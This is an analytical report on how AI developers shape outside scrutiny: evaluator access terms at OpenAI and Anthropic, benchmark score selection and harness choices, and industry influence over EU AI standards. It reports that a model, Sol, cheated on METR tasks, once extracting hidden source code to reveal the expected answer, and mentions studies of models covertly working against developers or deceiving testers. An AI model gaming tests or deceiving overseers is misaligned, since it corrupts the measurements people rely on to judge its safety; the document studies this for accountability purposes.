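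Apollo's terms are the best documented. It is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. They may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, and they must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

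*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of how it will publish. OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the redaction affects that conclusion. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, but OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, and careful investigators would want a second source anyway. But it also lets OpenAI block undocumented claims about its own managers. Apollo may also never get to speak to an engineer whom OpenAI did not select.

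METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained using rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR said then that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. METR and OpenAI have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

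Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027, it plans to study how the company uses the results in release decisions. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that OpenAI often has to approve each member of the assessors' teams.

Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks like contract work. In *FLARE-AI*'s terms, that would make Goodfire a second-party evaluator. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If so, Goodfire passed up a large sum to remain independent, but OpenAI might make another offer.

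Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, was harsher. The terms support Mowshowitz's narrower criticism, because an employee would not normally have to ask the company to choose whom they could talk to.

The following table compares the arrangements with the clearest terms. In each case the developer chose the evaluator or agreed to take part.

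| Evaluator and task | Access, including to staff | What the developer could block or remove | What the evaluator could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, gpt-oss review (2025) | Draft research, test transcripts, meetings with researchers | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed one removal |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) | Internal models and private answers from four companies | Each company's own private information; companies could also leave silently | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |
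| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Remote access to the model, written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR disclosed the approval process |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident (August 2026) | Internal records during six days on site | Non-public information | Report noted those important to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring (July–August 2026) | Code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information in the public summary | Could not disclose them independently |
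| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams; staff encouraged to talk | Narrow categories only | Can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (October 2026) | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November 2026) | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

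Evaluators' terms improved over the period, but not steadily. The monitoring review came after the *Frontier Risk Report* but had worse publication terms. METR's access also depended heavily on which company it was evaluating, and in November METR had more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo had at OpenAI.

### Where evaluators get their money

Reuters' reports on Anthropic's arrangements cover access and secrecy in detail but do not mention fees. Fees matter less to an evaluator that can raise money elsewhere. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and other research. An organisation with that much money can refuse a contract more easily than a small firm that depends on evaluation fees, but it can still get access to an unreleased model only from the model's developer.

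The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes independent audits. Under its written policy, it refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits, which pay for use of a company's models, from six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the policy and reports that AVERI took no payment for an audit of DeepMind.

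Credits are less tempting than cash because they cannot pay anyone's salary. They also come from several rivals, so no single company could halt AVERI's work by withdrawing its credits. Still, they save AVERI money on running tests, and the experiments on gifts suggest that even a small favour can influence a judgement. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

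Jefferson Public Radio reports that California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they judge. The state's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the law should require embedded evaluators for the most powerful AI systems.

### Trade secrets and rival companies

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders' access. An evaluator with employee-level access might learn how to train a better model, which would be very valuable to a competitor. The same few organisations also work for several developers. METR has handled private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its staff could accidentally disclose some of it.

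Evaluators can also be hacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but a developer deciding whether to let METR copy internal files could reasonably want stricter precautions.

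METR accepts much of this argument. In its note on Sol, it wrote that developers can reasonably check reports for accidental leaks. In 2025 it read both the full and redacted versions of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage people's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. It also publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument, so it was not simply deferring to the company. For a later risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Showing METR the removed text is a good solution when the secret itself does not matter to the public, because readers who trust METR can rely on its judgement of what is missing.

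It works less well when the secret is also evidence of danger. If a model learned to deceive its testers because of an unusual training method, the company would want to keep the method secret, but the public would need to know about it. Critics object to letting the company decide such cases. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a lopsided relationship, in which outside evaluators have no uniform rules to appeal to.

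Some proposed precautions could make evaluators less independent. The companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks. But an evaluator confined to a single client is less able to survive losing it than one with four clients, and is in much the same position as Andersen's partners in Houston. The companies have also discussed having employees watch evaluators work, which would make it harder for a worried engineer to talk to them in private. METR asked in October for private interviews with staff. Requiring evaluators to use company computers that cannot leave the building, as OpenAI did in the monitoring review, protects secrets with less harm to independence.

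### Softer findings without payment

An evaluator that takes no money and cares only about public safety can still have a good reason to soften a report. Suppose it finds a minor fault in a model and thinks that publishing the fault would raise its chance of losing access to the developer's next model from 10 to 15 per cent. The expected loss from publishing is then 5 per cent of the good it could do by testing the next model. If it considers that test more than 20 times as valuable as publishing the fault, it will leave the fault out.

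The developer need not make any threat, and the evaluator can honestly believe that it has served the public. But the same calculation applies to each later model, so the public may never hear about a long series of minor faults. A serious fault is more likely to be worth publishing, but publishing it may also anger the developer more. If doing so would raise the chance of losing access by 50 percentage points, the evaluator would publish only if it valued the finding at least half as much as the next test.

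METR's admissions fit this pattern closely. METR left some minor unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to preserve relationships, but stood by its conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators considered how their report might affect other developers' willingness to invite outsiders. Both are documented cases of access influencing what evaluators wrote, with no sign that payment was involved. Neither case shows an evaluator weakening or withholding a serious finding.

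This evidence comes from the evaluators themselves, who might not notice worse problems and would be reluctant to admit them. But METR volunteered these details, which an organisation determined to please developers would be unlikely to do. It has also published findings that embarrassed developers, including the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The organisations most influenced by a developer may be ones that publish no notes on their independence.

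Developers could do more harm by choosing who evaluates them than by persuading evaluators to soften their reports. A developer that never invites its harshest critics has no reports from them to soften, and nobody can count the evaluations that did not take place. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators in 2026, and their choices included respected critics of the industry's safety practices. This is some evidence of good faith, but the companies can choose differently next year.

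An outside body could test whether an evaluator softened its findings by comparing the draft written before the developer saw it with the published version. It would need confidential access to both, along with the developer's comments. This would reveal changes made at the developer's request, such as the deleted comparison in the gpt-oss review, but not claims the evaluator had already decided to leave out of the draft.

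## Benchmark records: who owns the tests and chooses the scores

A benchmark score depends on who writes the questions, which version of the model is entered, how the test conditions are set and which answers count. AI developers have taken part in most of these decisions, even though a benchmark looks harder to influence than a commissioned report because every model answers the same questions under the same scoring rule. The clearest example of inflated scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, although the people who run it say the effect is small. In most other cases, a developer had an opportunity to bias the result, or people disagreed honestly about how to measure it.

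### A maths test that OpenAI paid for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Earlier models from OpenAI and Google had scored less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). The problems were new and unpublished, so the answers should not have been in any model's training data. The research institute Epoch AI had created the test, but few readers knew that OpenAI had paid for it and had most of the answers.

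Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only ahead of the o3 announcement.

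Epoch AI explained who owned the FrontierMath problems only after one of its contractors complained in public. The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says most contributors believed the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI accepts that it could have told them an AI company was paying, and has promised that in future it will disclose funding and data access from the start.

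Epoch AI staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train o3 on the solutions, which would have been the crudest way to exploit them. A developer could also use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to find out which kinds of maths it needs more training in. There is no published evidence that OpenAI did any of these things.

Epoch AI's main safeguard is to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, pointed out that this holdout set did not yet exist when Epoch's staff first mentioned it. A model that had memorised answers should do worse on the holdout set than on the other 250 problems, but 50 problems are too few to reveal a modest leak. If a model can solve a quarter of the problems without leaked answers, its scores on the two sets will often differ by several percentage points by chance. Only a gap of about 13 points would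 be convincing, so a leak that added ten points to the score on the 250 problems could easily go unnoticed.

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath, and by September 2026 its model GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored around 83 per cent, which is reassuring because such a high score would have been unlikely if success depended mainly on access to the answers. Access might still explain part of the gap. FrontierMath gave OpenAI an opportunity for bias, and the late disclosure meant readers could not take this into account when o3's score made the news.

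### Publishing the best of many entries

On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could privately enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish a score only for the version they released. From January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions this way, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

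Private testing can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten versions, each with a true score of 1,200. Because the votes are only a sample, each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes only the highest score.

Let Φ(x) be the chance that a single error is below x standard deviations. The chance that all ten errors are below x is then Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, at x = 1.5, so the highest error is above 1.5 standard deviations half the time. The average highest error is slightly larger, at 1.54, because a few of the highest errors are very large. The developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,215 for a model whose true score is 1,200. With 27 versions, the expected inflation is about 2 standard deviations, or 20 points.

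Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the Arena leaderboard and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can exploit this noise by publishing the higher one.

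Arena argues more convincingly that the effect is small. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which dilutes any luck in the earlier votes. If a model gained 15 undeserved points from its first 1,000 votes, another 2,000 would reduce the error to about 5 points. Arena estimates that 50 private tests inflate a score by about 11 points once the model has 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win fewer than 52 per cent of contests.

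Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. A gain of 100 points from 10 equally good versions would require score errors with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the experiment with identical copies suggests.

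If the versions really differ, private testing can also help a developer find a better one, as Arena argues. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097. But the version that voters like most may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard. ArenaHard's results still closely track the Arena's rankings. Collecting more votes cannot correct for voters' tastes, because new voters probably have similar tastes.

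Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which gives them more to train on than smaller competitors have. Arena says its rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter as many versions as its capacity allows. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and believed Arena was showing its model to users too rarely. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI.

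Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the published score on average, but the size and duration of this bias are disputed. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response avoided the question of picking the best version. Arena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. However, under its September 2025 policy, the organisation, then called LMArena, still listed only models available to the public, so readers don't see the scores of versions that developers discard.

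Meta was also accused of publishing benchmark results from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the public one. Meta denied this, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). His statement is stronger evidence of deliberate bias than the number of private tests, because a company can have good reasons to test 27 versions.

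### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. On the day OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's creators published two scores for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.

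ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The run that scored 99.9 per cent was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

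OpenAI had argued for these features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI staff reported raising the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. Unlike OpenAI's own products, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

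The Decoder reported that ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built a system around it. This is a good objection to a harness made for particular games. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's settings, which are general memory features and contain no advice about the games.

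OpenAI and ARC Prize therefore disagreed in good faith about how to measure Astra. The higher score is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, and the lower one to someone comparing it with other companies' models. OpenAI gained 37 points by changing the method without changing the model, much as Philip Morris once got its cigarettes under a tar limit. But ARC Prize kept the old method, published both results and now lists both on its leaderboard.

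OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement to claim that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. News reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

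Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had also changed five other scores after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent and later returned to 4.2. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score dropped from 87.8 to 78 per cent before rising to 83. Two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test went up, so not every change helped OpenAI.

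OpenAI said it was correcting the figures and that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common, but he wants companies to explain them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford said that a company can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better scores. They noted that OpenAI had not published the number of questions in its hallucination test. A fall from 4.2 to 2 per cent could easily be luck on a test of 200 questions, but hardly on one of 2,000, so without the number of questions outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was correcting errors or looking for flattering results.

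### Deciding whether cheating counts

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule alone. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

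METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the tasks where Sol cheated gave 71 hours.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent if the tester excludes those five tasks. The model scores below 50 per cent under the first rule and above it under the other two.

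None of these rules is fully satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model for finding flaws in the test. Excluding tasks where the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, and the resulting estimate had a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

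METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. As with other tests of potentially dangerous abilities, it is unclear which result the developer would have preferred. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the report, but the scoring shows no sign of bias. A developer free to publish only one of the figures could have misled readers much more easily.

### A contestant that retires the test

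SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix problems in real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers screen an older test and keep 500 of its problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82. Most of these problems were flawed because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. One check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some official solutions or problem details from memory.

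If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best model had already reached 80.9, so there was little left to measure. This supports OpenAI's decision, but the audit covered only problems that OpenAI's own model had struggled with. That sample would reveal overly strict checks but few overly lenient ones, because lenient checks make a problem easier to pass.

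OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI had developed. Five months later it audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review using AI agents found 27.4 per cent of the 731 public problems broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1 per cent. The best scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which would have been impossible unless models passed some of the broken problems. They may have passed because some checks were too lenient, a fault this audit did look for. The engineers found it was the most common fault, affecting 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

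OpenAI had an interest in both decisions, because a developer can gain by discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the second audit came out as OpenAI released Sol. But in the first audit, OpenAI published examples of the flawed problems, which others can check. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

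The audits therefore look like sound criticism from an interested party. Such a party could be biased in choosing which benchmarks to audit and when to publish the results. A company that audited only the tests it was losing could retire them one by one, even if all its criticisms were accurate. Regular audits by an organisation with no competing model would prevent this.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

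A developer can also choose a safety benchmark that mainly rewards knowledge and reasoning, and its next model will then do better almost automatically. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths and reading. They put the tests on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models:

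capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in all the scores. Ren and colleagues then correlated the models' ranking on it with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

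| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising models that know more than their supervisors | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
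| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general ability. More capable models did better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but they were also more likely to flatter users and answered more questions about dangerous biology correctly. A developer could therefore make the same model look safer or more dangerous by choosing different benchmarks.

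The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96. When a formula that isolated calibration error was applied to the same questions, the correlation was 0.20.

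A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If better reasoning stops a model from giving false medical advice, its users are safer. But Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve anyway, so a developer should not claim special credit for solving them. They suggest reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

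Their study mainly shows that companies could make misleading claims, because a correlation cannot show why a company chose a benchmark. They give one example of misuse, in which Google DeepMind reported a version of a bias test with a correlation of 0.77 as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that version only for comparison. Ren and colleagues describe this as a mistake, and it may well have been one.

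Later studies have found weaker links, partly because they measure behaviour instead of knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models tend to choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to act harmfully, while Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly as capable and behaved much better.

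The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a measure of misaligned behaviour among its original 21 models. The correlation was +0.54 among six newer models, +0.01 among another 13, and −0.16 among all 40. Ren and colleagues' strongest results are unlikely to be due to chance, since a correlation of 0.8 among 26 models has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. But their models date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark that was independent of capability then may not be now. A developer defending a safety benchmark could choose models that give the correlation it wants, so researchers should fix the list of models before they see the scores.

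## Committee records: who writes AI standards and expert reports

Company employees and consultants hold many of the seats on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how many because the committee does not publish its members' employers. Holding seats does not prove that companies influence the standards. In the best-documented dispute on the committee, large technology companies reportedly pushed for an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited, but the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable.

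### How a draft moves through JTC 21

In JTC 21, experts write and argue over the text in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation comes from a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. The head of a delegation must present that position even if her employer dislikes it.

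A company can therefore send experts to the working groups, join the mirror committees that decide how countries vote, or do both. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, explains why this favours multinationals. A small German firm can join DIN, the German standards body, but a company with branches in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. In a country where it has no branch, it may be able to pay a consultant who has an office there.

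One expert told the group about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Because the working groups decide by consensus, this can mislead a chair who is trying to judge how much the participants agree. If seven of 20 people at a meeting work for one company, 35 per cent of the participants represent a single interest. If the others all work for different organisations, that company is one of 14 employers, or 7 per cent.

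Companies can also gain by supplying the first draft of a standard. Working groups often begin with no text and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias, for example, can offer it as a draft. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. The policy may still be the best text available, and other members can amend it, but they start from one company's view of the problem.

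### The price of a seat

National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. The time required is probably a bigger burden. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the work for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said attending meetings and collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit, needed nine months just to get access to the documents. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

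EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers one recognised organisation each, with a right to take part in standards work but no vote. The EU also funds these organisations. The European Commission puts the average yearly grants at €1.65 million for the small-business body, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental body and €366,000 for the workers' body ETUC. The grants have to cover all their work on standards, including those for toys and batteries as well as AI. A Commission evaluation found that the money offset most of their costs, but the organisations still reported trouble with the length of the process and the expense of taking part.

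Small Business Standards, ANEC and the environmental body have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental body mostly observes. But small businesses also have a commercial interest in AI rules. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants has at least as much reason as Microsoft to want a standard that is cheap to comply with.

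### A hundred and forty-three names

JTC 21 does not publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others named as members, and checked conference profiles and similar pages. This produced 143 names.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
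| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each.

The group admits that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission told it that more than 200 experts had registered. If exactly 200 had registered, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies could have accounted for anywhere from 39 to about 68 per cent of them, depending on who the other 57 were. The more recent figure of over 1,000 contributors would make the range much wider.

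Consultants have an obvious reason to mention their seats on JTC 21 online, since they use LinkedIn to find clients, whereas civil servants gain little by doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee. A company that wanted to hide how many of its staff were members could also tell them not to post. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

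The mirror committees provide firmer evidence because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Industry also held more than half the seats in France and Britain, where two of the 89 members came from civil society. These lists support the claim that industry is the largest group, at least in these three countries, but they do not show that a few American companies control that group, since the Dutch list, for example, includes several branches of Philips.

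The European Commission has given two different answers about whether most of the committee's experts come from industry. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a natural feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That answer came from a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025.

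The membership may have changed, or industry's experts may have been less likely to fill in the questionnaire. The two answers could also differ because consultants were classified differently. If all 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list had called themselves independent, companies would make up only 38 per cent of it. A consultant whose largest client is a developer is hardly independent when assessing that developer's products, while one who mainly advises hospitals might be. The questionnaire results are on CEN-CENELEC's private platform, so outsiders cannot see how consultants were classified.

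### The standard that Microsoft edited

To show that a company's seats affected a standard, someone would have to trace a clause from proposal to adopted text and show that the committee would otherwise have written something else. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Commission does this for any clause in a JTC 21 draft, and the closest case concerns a whole document.

European committees often adopt standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. In December 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81 per cent of CENELEC's came from IEC. Agreements between the organisations give priority to international standards that meet European needs. This route appeals to multinationals because they can then follow one standard everywhere. Consumer groups and unions have less reason to favour it, since their seats at JTC 21 do not automatically entitle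 them to join the international committee.

That committee had produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited it and also became JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European standard. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard.

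The main objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a CV ranker disadvantaged older applicants, the standard's definition would let its developer weigh the likely cost of lawsuits against the profit from selling it, whereas under the Act's the developer has to consider the applicants who lose out on jobs. The expert said nobody had challenged the standard's definition internationally until European members had to apply it to a law.

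JTC 21 decided to go through the text line by line, keep what suited the Act and write the rest from scratch. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The European replacement, EN 18286, became the first AI standard to gain legal force under the Act.

The companies therefore failed to get the standard they reportedly wanted, even though one of their employees had edited it and was also editing the European text. This is evidence against the idea that editing a standard is enough to control its outcome, but it does not show that the companies had no effect. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of the international wording may have survived the line-by-line review. Comparing the two published standards could identify such wording, but not who argued for keeping it.

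Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies had caused delays deliberately, but offered no proof. Companies did benefit when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed new dates instead of tying the rules to the publication of standards. Delaying a standard will therefore no longer postpone the rules unless legislators agree to another postponement.

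### A smaller group finishes the drafts

The delay also changed who writes the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to set up a small drafting group, limited to experts who were already active, to finish six of its most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments.

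This is a reasonable way to finish an overdue document, since a hundred people can't edit a paragraph together. But the experts who are already active are the ones whose employers can pay for their time. A volunteer from a disability charity who attended one meeting in three might have spoken up while the working group was writing the text, but now she will see it only when it is nearly finished.

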